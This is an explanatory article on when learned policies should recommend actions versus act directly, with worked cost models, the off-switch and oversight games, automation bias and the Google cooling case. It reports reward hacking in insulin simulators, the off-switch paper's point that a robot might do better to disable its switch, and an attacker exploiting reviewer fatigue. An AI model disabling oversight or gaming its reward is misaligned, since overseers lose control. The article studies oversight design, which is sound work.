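# Decision support versus autonomous action for learned policies in consequential domains

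## Learned policies and the ways to deploy them

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to data or experience, that maps the current situation to an action. An organisation can use it in two ways. In recommendation mode, the policy proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. In direct control, the policy's action takes effect without a person approving it first, though a program may still check it. The choice comes up wherever a wrong action is expensive or dangerous, such as in cooling a data centre, keeping aircraft apart, dosing insulin, treating sepsis, deciding whom to detain before trial, or letting a software agent run commands on a user's computer. Much of the disagreement is about whether people who approve recommendations catch the bad ones or defer to them, and what is lost by requiring their approval when the recommendation is good.

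### Policy and reward

A controller might set the insulin dose of a hospital patient with type 1 diabetes every four hours. The patient's body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low. At each step the controller reads the *state*, which consists of recent glucose measurements, doses and meals, and outputs an *action*, which is a dose. The policy is the whole mapping from states to doses.

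Reinforcement learning is a way of getting such a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After every action the training program computes a number, the *reward*, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. The quantity it tries to maximise is the *return*. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the return of a policy π under a reward function R as

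J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, E is the average over everything that might happen while the policy runs, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor (1 − γ) only rescales the sum.

Cumulative effects matter a good deal for drugs because each dose's effects are delayed and persistent. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) treats this as the central difficulty. A dose that looks fine at the next reading can cause harm at the one after, when a second dose has added to its effects.

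Medicine has no ready-made reward, so someone has to write one. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) attributes the difficulty of doing so to two conflicting goals, keeping glucose from going too high and from going too low. The simplest reward gives a point when glucose is in the healthy range and nothing otherwise, so a policy earns nothing for bringing high glucose only partway down. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) reports that this reward carried too little information at high glucose, and that the resulting policies sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. More elaborate rewards can go wrong in more ways. *GUIDE* (2026), a system that suggests actions such as eating or injecting to people with type 1 diabetes, adds up six terms covering glucose, meals, insulin, sleep, stability and repetition, with coefficients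 its designers had to choose.

### When the reward is wrong

A misspecified reward is a training objective that scores some behaviour higher than the people affected would want. Suppose the hospital's reward deducts 1 point for every unit of insulin and 3 points for every four-hour interval that ends with glucose out of range. There are reasons to penalise insulin use. Insulin costs money, and *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* penalises high doses to avoid insulin resistance. But if a patient needs 4 units per interval to stay in range, giving the insulin loses 4 points and withholding it loses only 3. A learning algorithm that correctly maximises this reward will therefore repeatedly give the patient no insulin, which is a medical emergency for someone with type 1 diabetes. If the deduction for leaving the range were 10 points, giving the 4 units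 would score better.

Laidlaw and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. They trained a policy on a reward that emphasized saving money, then judged it by a separate measure of the patient's health. On the health measure (in thousands, higher is better), the baseline policy scored −72.6, the policy trained to save money scored −599.0, and a policy trained directly on the health measure scored −43.4.

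The money-saving reward had looked reasonable beforehand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the same set-up, describes it as covering hospital visits as well as insulin. Under the baseline policy it correlated with health, presumably because sick patients cost more to treat. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of *reward hacking* on this pattern. The training reward correlates with the true reward in the situations a baseline policy visits, but a policy optimised for the training reward earns less true reward than the baseline. This happens because optimisation leads the policy into situations where the correlation no longer holds.

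A more capable learner does not fix this. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine misspecified rewards and saw the true reward drop in five cases. More capable policies often scored higher on the training reward and lower on the true one. Their glucose case is the reverse of Laidlaw's, since the training reward counted only health risk while the true reward also included the cost of treatment. Whether a reward is misspecified therefore depends on whose preferences define the true reward.

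This makes it appealing to have a person approve each action a policy recommends. A nurse who sees very high glucose and a recommended insulin dose of zero can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about the reward. Subtler errors are harder to catch. Laidlaw and colleagues also plot two glucose policies that choose nearly the same doses, except that one is more likely to give slightly less insulin. Over time, that policy leaves typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They draw a lesson about training methods, but it also applies to approval, because a person who judges each dose by itself could approve every one.

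### Five ways to deploy the same policy

Engineers have used graded scales for decades to describe how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Five arrangements cover most of the ways to deploy the insulin controller.

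| Mode | Who starts the dose | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A nurse, who sets the pump by hand | The suggestion lapses and the current treatment continues |
| Approval of each action | The controller proposes; a nurse's confirmation starts the pump | The dose waits, and the patient gets the fallback |
| Action unless vetoed in time | The controller, after a countdown | The pump delivers the dose |
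| Action within fixed rules | The controller, once a program has checked the dose | The pump delivers a permitted dose, or the fallback in place of a forbidden one |
| Unchecked action | The controller | The pump delivers the dose |

Advice only and approval of each action are both forms of recommendation mode, but they differ in which choice is easier for a busy nurse. With advice only, the nurse has to do work to follow the recommendation but none to ignore it. Approval of each action uses an approval gate, a step that holds a proposed action until a person or a program approves it. The nurse can then follow the recommendation with one click, but has to work out another dose to depart from it (an *override*).

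The gate also needs a *fallback*, the action that replaces a rejected or blocked one. No fallback is neutral, because giving no insulin when a request goes unanswered harms the patient who needed those 4 units, while continuing the last approved rate may harm a patient whose glucose has since dropped.

The remaining modes are forms of direct control. In one, the policy acts when a countdown ends unless someone vetoes the action, so a nurse who is busy at another bed has in effect consented. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and a veto that nobody has time to use is a good example. Another mode relies on correction afterwards. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes this in its grading of autonomy, where users can override automatic decisions or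 compensate for them later. This is weak protection for insulin, because sugar can offset a dose but nobody can remove it once it has been given.

Under fixed rules, a program called a *shield* checks the policy's actions and blocks or replaces any that could break a stated safety rule, such as "no insulin when glucose is already low". A shield runs without human attention, but it enforces only the rules someone has written. The rule above would not stop a policy from withholding insulin from a patient with high glucose. Some simulations replace the approver with a program. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy recommends doses and meals, and a model of patient acceptance with built-in safety gates filters them.

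*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* cites earlier work by Endsley and Kaber for the view that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with a low probability of failure. Dosing a patient hardly fits that description, because meals, sleep and infections can change the dose the patient needs.

Real systems mix the modes, and the labels can mislead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, sorts software agents by the user's role, such as "approver". The agent asks the approver only after a failure, in a high-risk state, or under conditions that call for the user's approval, so it takes most actions under direct control, without approval. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open question for this role.

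### Catch rate and false rejection rate

Judging whether an approval gate separates good recommendations from bad ones requires two numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of bad recommendations that the gate stops, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of good recommendations that it stops. Hospitals and software companies can most easily measure the share of all recommendations that people approve, but neither rate can be calculated from that figure alone.

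Say the controller makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad, and three doctors each review the full set. Each approves 950.

- The first doctor rejects exactly the 50 bad doses, for a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0%.
- The second rejects 50 good doses and lets every bad one through. The catch rate is 0% and the false rejection rate 5.3% (50 of 950).
- The third rejects every twentieth request without reading it. If the bad doses fall evenly through the list, both rates are 5%.

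In general, if b is the share of bad recommendations, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [ b·c + (1 − b)·f ]

That single equation has two unknowns, the catch rate and the false rejection rate, and usually a third, because b is usually unknown too. It therefore can't determine either rate, except when the gate approves everything. In that case the false rejection rate is zero, and so is the catch rate if there were any bad recommendations. How high the catch rate must be to justify the delay and the lost good actions is a separate calculation, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

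Measuring c and f requires knowing which recommendations were bad without relying on the approver's verdict. This is hard on a ward because nobody observes what a rejected dose would have done. Experimenters avoid the problem by inserting the errors themselves.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or lack of alerts instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, a person follows wrong advice, as when a nurse confirms a dose that conflicts with the glucose chart. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a patient's glucose is falling but nobody checks because no alert appears. The catch rate covers only errors of commission, because a gate can stop only what the machine proposes.

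The idea of automation bias comes from human-factors research on aviation, where designers had introduced automated aids to reduce human error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. They reported that people without the computer did better than those with a very reliable but imperfect one.

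*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives fuller numbers for what looks like the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The aid failed to announce 6 of the events, and for another 6 it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

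Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 among students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six. The students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, so blind faith in it does not seem to explain these errors.

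The aid was still useful. Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for those without it, so working unaided was better only in the events where the aid failed. But a high approval rate can hide a weak check. The aid gave 88 right instructions and 6 wrong ones, and the students followed about 83 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. That "approval rate" of roughly 92% sounds like sensible use of a good tool, but the catch rate was only about 35%. The false rejection rate was at most 6%. These were students doing a low-stakes task with only six planted errors of each sort, so the exact percentages should not be applied to doctors or pilots.

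Later researchers have drawn the boundary between automation bias and complacency differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use "automation bias" for wrong advice and "complacency" for missing advice. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), note that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and propose a single model for both. They find that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention, which is fairly typical of a hospital ward.

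Repetition probably makes people's scrutiny worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on research into automation, describes users of software agents who keep approving prompts to keep the work moving and stop paying close attention to them. The paper calls this "approval fatigue"; a more general word is *habituation*, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. Skitka's students worked through eight trials of about eight minutes each, whereas a nurse with ten patients on a four-hourly controller would face 60 requests a day.

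## When an approval step is worth having

An approval step prevents some of the harm that bad recommendations would do, but it adds a burden to every decision, including the good ones. A short calculation shows when the step is worth having.

### The cost condition

Let p be the share of recommendations that are bad, and L the harm that a bad one does if it takes effect. Under direct control, the average loss per decision is p·L. A gate with catch rate h lets through only a share 1 − h of the bad recommendations. It also stops a share f of the good ones, at a cost of c each, and every review costs r in the reviewer's time and in delay. The average loss with the gate is therefore

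p·(1 − h)·L + (1 − p)·f·c + r

(In the approval-rate equation above, c was the catch rate. Here it is a cost.) The gate beats direct control when this loss is smaller than p·L, which simplifies to

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·c + r

The left side is the harm the gate prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. The condition assumes that the fallback is harmless, so stopping a bad action prevents all of its harm.

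In an invented case, 2% of recommendations are bad, and each bad one does 100 units of harm. The reviewer rejects 10% of the good ones, which loses 5 units each time, and every review adds a loss of 0.2. Wrong rejections then lose an average of 0.98 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.49 units per decision, and adding the loss from the review brings the right side to 0.69. Whether the approval step is worth having then depends on the share of bad recommendations the reviewer catches.

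| Catch rate | Harm prevented per decision | Net gain over direct control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.60 | +0.91 |
| 0.345 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.41 |

If the reviewers were like the students in Skitka's study, who caught about 35% of their aid's wrong instructions, this approval step would almost exactly break even. The match is a coincidence, because the example's numbers are invented, but it gives an idea of how much automation bias there can be before an approval step is no longer worth having.

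A better policy also makes the gate less useful. If only 0.5% of recommendations are bad, a reviewer who still catches 80% of them prevents 0.40 units of harm per decision, less than the 0.70 lost to the review itself. The gate is worth having at that error rate only if the bad actions are more harmful. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, for example, it prevents 4 units per decision. A low error rate is therefore a weak argument for removing a gate unless the size of the worst errors is also known.

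### When the fallback does harm

If a nurse rejects a wrong recommendation of no insulin and the pump's fallback is also to give none, the catch has achieved nothing until someone enters another dose. Let K be the harm that the fallback does when it replaces a bad recommendation. Each catch now prevents only L − K, and the condition becomes

p·h·(L − K) > (1 − p)·f·c + r

In the invented case, the reviewer who catches 80% of bad recommendations breaks even when K is about 57. If K exceeds L, catching one makes things worse, so a recommendation should count as bad only if it is worse than the fallback.

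A harmful fallback usually also raises c, because patients get the fallback when the nurse mistakenly rejects a correct dose. If c rises from 5 to 15 and K stays at zero, even the 80% reviewer's gate loses 0.07 per decision. Much of a gate's value on a ward therefore comes from the approver's ability to supply a better dose quickly, which the catch rate doesn't measure.

### The off-switch game

The condition above takes the designer's side. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked at the same choice from the machine's side and asked when a robot that aims to benefit a human has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative. The human's decision depends on U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

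- act at once, which gives the human U;
- switch itself off, which gives 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or presses the switch (0).

If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human allows every beneficial action and stops every harmful one, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. Waiting helps because the human's decision reveals the sign of U. If the robot would otherwise have acted, waiting prevents the harmful actions. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, waiting allows the beneficial ones. A robot that is certain of U learns nothing from the decision, and it does better not to wait if the human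 might err.

The invented case fits this game. Relative to a fallback worth 0, a good action is worth +5 and a bad one −100, so the average action is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9 and an unsupervised robot should act. Waiting for a perfect human adds 2. Waiting for one who catches 80% of bad actions and rejects 10% of good ones adds 1.11, or 0.91 after the review cost, as before. The game also allows switching the policy off altogether, which the cost condition leaves out. If more than about 4.8% of these recommendations were bad, the fallback would be better than unsupervised action, and the approval step would be worth having only if it did better than the fallback.

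To see what human error does to the gain, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

At β near 0 the human is always right, and at very large β the human is tossing a coin. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human reverses what the robot would have done. The second term is what the robot would lose if those reversals were random. Waiting is worthwhile if the robot's uncertainty and the human's discernment together outweigh that loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an extreme case where they don't, in which a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler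 to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

This kind of error differs from automation bias, which leads people to say yes too often. A noisily rational human errs mostly when little is at stake. In the invented case with β = 20, the human still stops 99% of the harmful actions, but the approval step fails because the human also stops 44% of the good ones. Waiting loses 0.16 per decision, before subtracting anything for the review itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the normal distribution and this error model typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

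Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot more unsure of its objective than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer to the human but lowers the value it produces. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their game also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the human's choice. A robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

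### Choosing when to ask

An approval step need not cover every action. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions in which the agent chooses when to request review. At each step, a fixed, previously trained policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses "play" (carry it out) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only when the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent asking at the right times.

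Their first theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation. If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. This requires two assumptions:

- The interaction is a *Markov potential game*, which means that a single shared function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes strategy.
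- Any part of the human's value that lies outside the potential does not fall when the agent asks less. Overman and Bayati call this the "ask-burden" assumption.

If the switch doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the potential. The human's value is the potential plus a remainder, which by assumption doesn't fall, so the switch doesn't lower the human's value either.

The guarantee depends mostly on its assumptions. The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, but then anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. This excludes the case of a misspecified reward, where the two differ. Overman and Bayati allow for small differences. If each player's reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's discounted return by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ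 is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 that bound is 400κ, which is a weak guarantee unless κ is tiny.

They prove two more results for a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. First, if any pair of strategies avoids unsafe actions, then some safe pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can reduce oversight further by changing strategy alone while staying safe. Second, the loss in task performance is at most ε/(1 − γ), provided that each correction causes a loss of no more than ε. When the correction is a shutdown, the bound holds only if shutting down is nearly as good as continuing, so a harmless fallback is again required, here as an explicit condition.

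Overman and Bayati tested the scheme in two simulated settings. In the first, they trained a policy to cross a grid, then added lava to its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but not the best way round it, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. After further training, the agent and the human avoided the lava completely, and each intervened on 28.2% of steps. The second setting used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with one language model as the agent and another as the human. On held-out tasks, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseeing model's rates were similar. No people took part, and the outcome was always safe when the agent asked in a risky situation and the simulated human oversaw, so the experiments show that two programs can learn when to involve a reviewer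 who never errs.

In practice, a human supervisor often has less information about the proposed action than the machine does. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds this gap to the model. The human knows what she values and the machine has information about whether its proposal is sound, but neither has access to the other's information.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator on the floor can't see. The grab is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, while stopping is worth 0. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the grab's average value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she would approve it. If she treats the robot's request for review as routine, the request doesn't change her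 estimate or her decision. Asking also carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls.

The accident can be avoided if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the grab is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would want this. Asking is worthwhile once that chance exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. On average, the arrangement gains 96 per decision compared with never asking. The operator's prior estimate of the chance of a hazard no longer affects whether the robot should ask. Without this shared understanding, she intervenes only if that estimate is already above 34%.

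So the same person's catch rate for the same action can vary widely depending on what she can infer from a request for approval. If the gate sends her every action, she learns nothing about any of them from being asked. Tong suggests making requests credible, or scarce enough to be informative. The sharpest results cover a single decision with two possible states of the shelf and two kinds of operator, and they assume that the robot and the operator share the same goal. Over repeated decisions, she could also learn from accidents, or the robot could accept a penalty for asking until she takes its requests seriously. Tong doesn't settle what mix of the two is best.

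### A reviewer who tires

Scarce requests have another advantage if the reviewer's attention is limited. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests have already arrived. After n requests it is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, n − C))

The reviewer's catch rate is 100% for the first C requests, then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a floor of 20%. A nurse with C = 25 who reviews 60 requests a day would have a catch rate of about 30% by the last one, below the 34.5% needed to break even in the invented case.

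Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan deliberately included many hard cases and labelled every action by hand. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Under a penalty table that treated review as nearly infallible, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost every action to the reviewer. Once the reviewer could tire, sending every action let more dangerous ones through than sending about two thirds of them.

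| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the lowest-scoring actions run automatically, some dangerous ones escape review, but the reviewer has more attention for the rest. In the cost condition, r is too low if it counts only the reviewer's time, because each review also leaves less attention for later ones. When p·L is 2, a review that lowers the catch rate by 0.02 adds 0.04 to the expected loss on each later decision. Over 20 remaining requests, that adds up to 0.8, four times the direct cost of the review.

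An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. Turan simulates a reviewer with a capacity of 25. If the policy sends 88% of routine actions for review, the reviewer approves the malicious action 40% of the time after 50 routine ones. If the policy sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 routine actions.

Turan uses a model rather than a study of people, and the finding that more review can lower safety follows from the assumed shape of the decline. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and those who approve software agents' requests may tire in a different pattern, which would have to be measured. The shares of dangerous actions that get through are high because the risk scorer is weak and the cases are hard, so only the direction of the comparison is of general interest.

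### Are people and AI better together?

In all of these models, the approver's skill is an assumption. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides experimental evidence on that skill, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the evidence is mostly about recommendation mode.

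Combinations of a person and an AI system did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results. Adding an AI system usually helped the person, but an organisation that knew which of the two was better at the task would on average have done better to use that one alone.

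The average combines two opposite results. Combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that found both patterns using the same design. The AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, an approval step works worst on tasks where the AI outperforms people, which are also the tasks where the case for letting it act directly is strongest.

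The type of task also mattered. Decisions among fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while creating open-ended content showed a gain (g = 0.19) that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help people judge a recommendation, made no significant difference.

These results are weaker evidence against approval gates than they seem, because most such experiments score average performance and don't weight errors by the harm they would do. In the invented case, direct control is right 98% of the time. With the 80% reviewer, the gate lets through 90% of the good actions and stops 80% of the bad ones, so it is right only 89.8% of the time. It still gains 0.91 per decision, because the errors it prevents are twenty times as harmful as the ones it adds. The pooled figure is better evidence about tasks where all mistakes do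 about the same harm.

Later work has questioned how general the loss is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022–23 alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials in which participants were never told the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with this feedback. In those conditions, the human–AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

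The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, and with both it was 0.30, though the 95% interval for the latter ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Even if the effect is real, it may be hard to reproduce at a hospital approval step, where nobody sees what a rejected dose would have done.

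Newer systems have not removed the loss so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI on an almost entirely different set of studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that also tested the AI alone). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers, so individual entries may be wrong. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison is exploratory, but it supports giving people the decisions they are good at over having them approve everything.

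## Data-centre cooling: from recommendations to direct control

Google first used learned cooling policies to recommend actions that operators carried out, and later let the policies control the equipment directly. In a data centre, chilled water carries heat from the servers to chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers. The operators or the policy must decide how many machines to run and choose their *setpoints*, the target values, such as a water temperature, that the equipment is set to maintain. The best value for each setting depends on the weather, the heat load and all the other settings, so good rules are hard to write by hand.

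### Recommendations to operators

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version of the system, which Google built with DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by its parent company. The developers trained a group of neural networks on past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommendations that would take the plant outside its limits. Operators vetted the recommendations before implementing them.

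Google tested the system on one live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off. Evans and Gao report that, compared with when the recommendations were off, the site used 40% less energy for cooling and had 15% less PUE overhead (the part of the ratio above 1). Their graph covers a single "typical day". Cooling is only part of a building's energy use, so the saving for the whole building is smaller than 40%. At a hypothetical site with a PUE of 1.12, cutting the overhead by 15% would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6% of the building's energy.

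Evans and Gao don't report how many recommendations the operators rejected, or whether the rejected ones were bad, so their trial doesn't show how often operators caught bad recommendations or rejected good ones.

### Why the operators wanted a change

Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the system was directly controlling the cooling at several Google data centres. They attribute the change to the operators, who had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. 9to5Google, a technology news site, reported at the time that the operators also wanted finer and more frequent adjustments, with fewer mistakes.

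The new system acts every five minutes, so an operator who had to approve each action would face 96 requests in an eight-hour shift. In Turan's model, the catch rate of a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests would fall to its minimum of 20% about five and a half hours into that shift. The model is hypothetical, but it suggests that approving actions this often would be tiring and a poor check.

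### The five-minute cycle

Gamble and Gao describe the following cycle:

1. A program in the cloud takes a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards actions in which it has low confidence and looks for the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy the safety constraints.
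4. The program checks its choice against a list of constraints that the operators have defined, then sends it to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks the instruction against its own constraints.
6. If the instruction passes, the local system carries it out.

Discarding low-confidence actions matters because the program chooses from billions of combinations. If it took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, it would tend to pick actions whose energy use it had underestimated. The companies list eight safety mechanisms in all.

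| Mechanism | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Actions that look good only because the prediction is poor |
| Two checks before execution | Errors in the cloud program, or local limits that it lacks |
| Continuous monitoring | Actions that pass both checks but still take the plant past a limit |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A violation that continues until an operator notices it |
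| Smooth transfer during failover | Sudden changes when control passes from one system to another |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost connection or an outdated instruction |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | A plant left without a controller when the AI is off |
| Human override | Problems that operators can see but no constraint covers |

Operators can exit AI control at any time, and the plant then returns to its ordinary rules. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which keeps it away from riskier conditions but reduces the savings. Both checks depend on constraints that people thought to write down. Gamble and Gao offer no proof that these constraints are sufficient, whereas the designers of a formally derived shield would try to provide one.

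### Two savings claims

Gamble and Gao report average savings of around 30% in the energy needed per ton of cooling (a ton is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kW), compared with the sites' performance before AI control. Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months, while the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

The 40% savings reported when operators approved actions and the 30% reported after they stopped aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that savings fell. The earlier figure compares the same site with the system on and off, while the later one compares several sites with their own past. The narrower operating range also held savings down. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement over time to the additional data, but a historical baseline can't separate that from changes in weather or equipment. Both savings figures come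 from company blog posts, without enough data for an outsider to check them.

One operator quoted in the 2018 post was amazed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In recommendation mode, an operator might well have rejected such an unfamiliar action.

### A trial in commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give a much fuller account of a related system in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provides building-management systems, so the developers were again testing their own system. They describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify the data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a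 public primary source establishing that it was, but the system used a learned policy either way.

Every five minutes, the controller generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy 59 constraints on the settings. Ten neural networks predict each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities that must stay within limits, such as water temperatures. For each quantity, the controller adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average, and discards the action if the total exceeds the limit.

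Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F. The controller adds the standard deviation of its predictions to their average, so it discards an action with an average of 44.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, which total 45.2. It keeps an action with an average of 44.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which total 44.8, although that average is closer to the limit. The controller usually scores energy use the same way, which favours actions whose effects it can predict well. In 5% of decisions, it instead tries a promising but uncertain action to learn from the result.

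Nobody individually approves the outputs that Luo and colleagues call "recommendations". The building's operator flips a switch to allow AI control. The building-management system then runs its own safety checks on the actions and accepts those that pass, until AI control is turned off by a person or automatically. Automatic shutoff occurs if the controller breaks a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or finds no permissible action. The ordinary rule-based controller then takes over, and a person has to flip the switch again to restart the AI.

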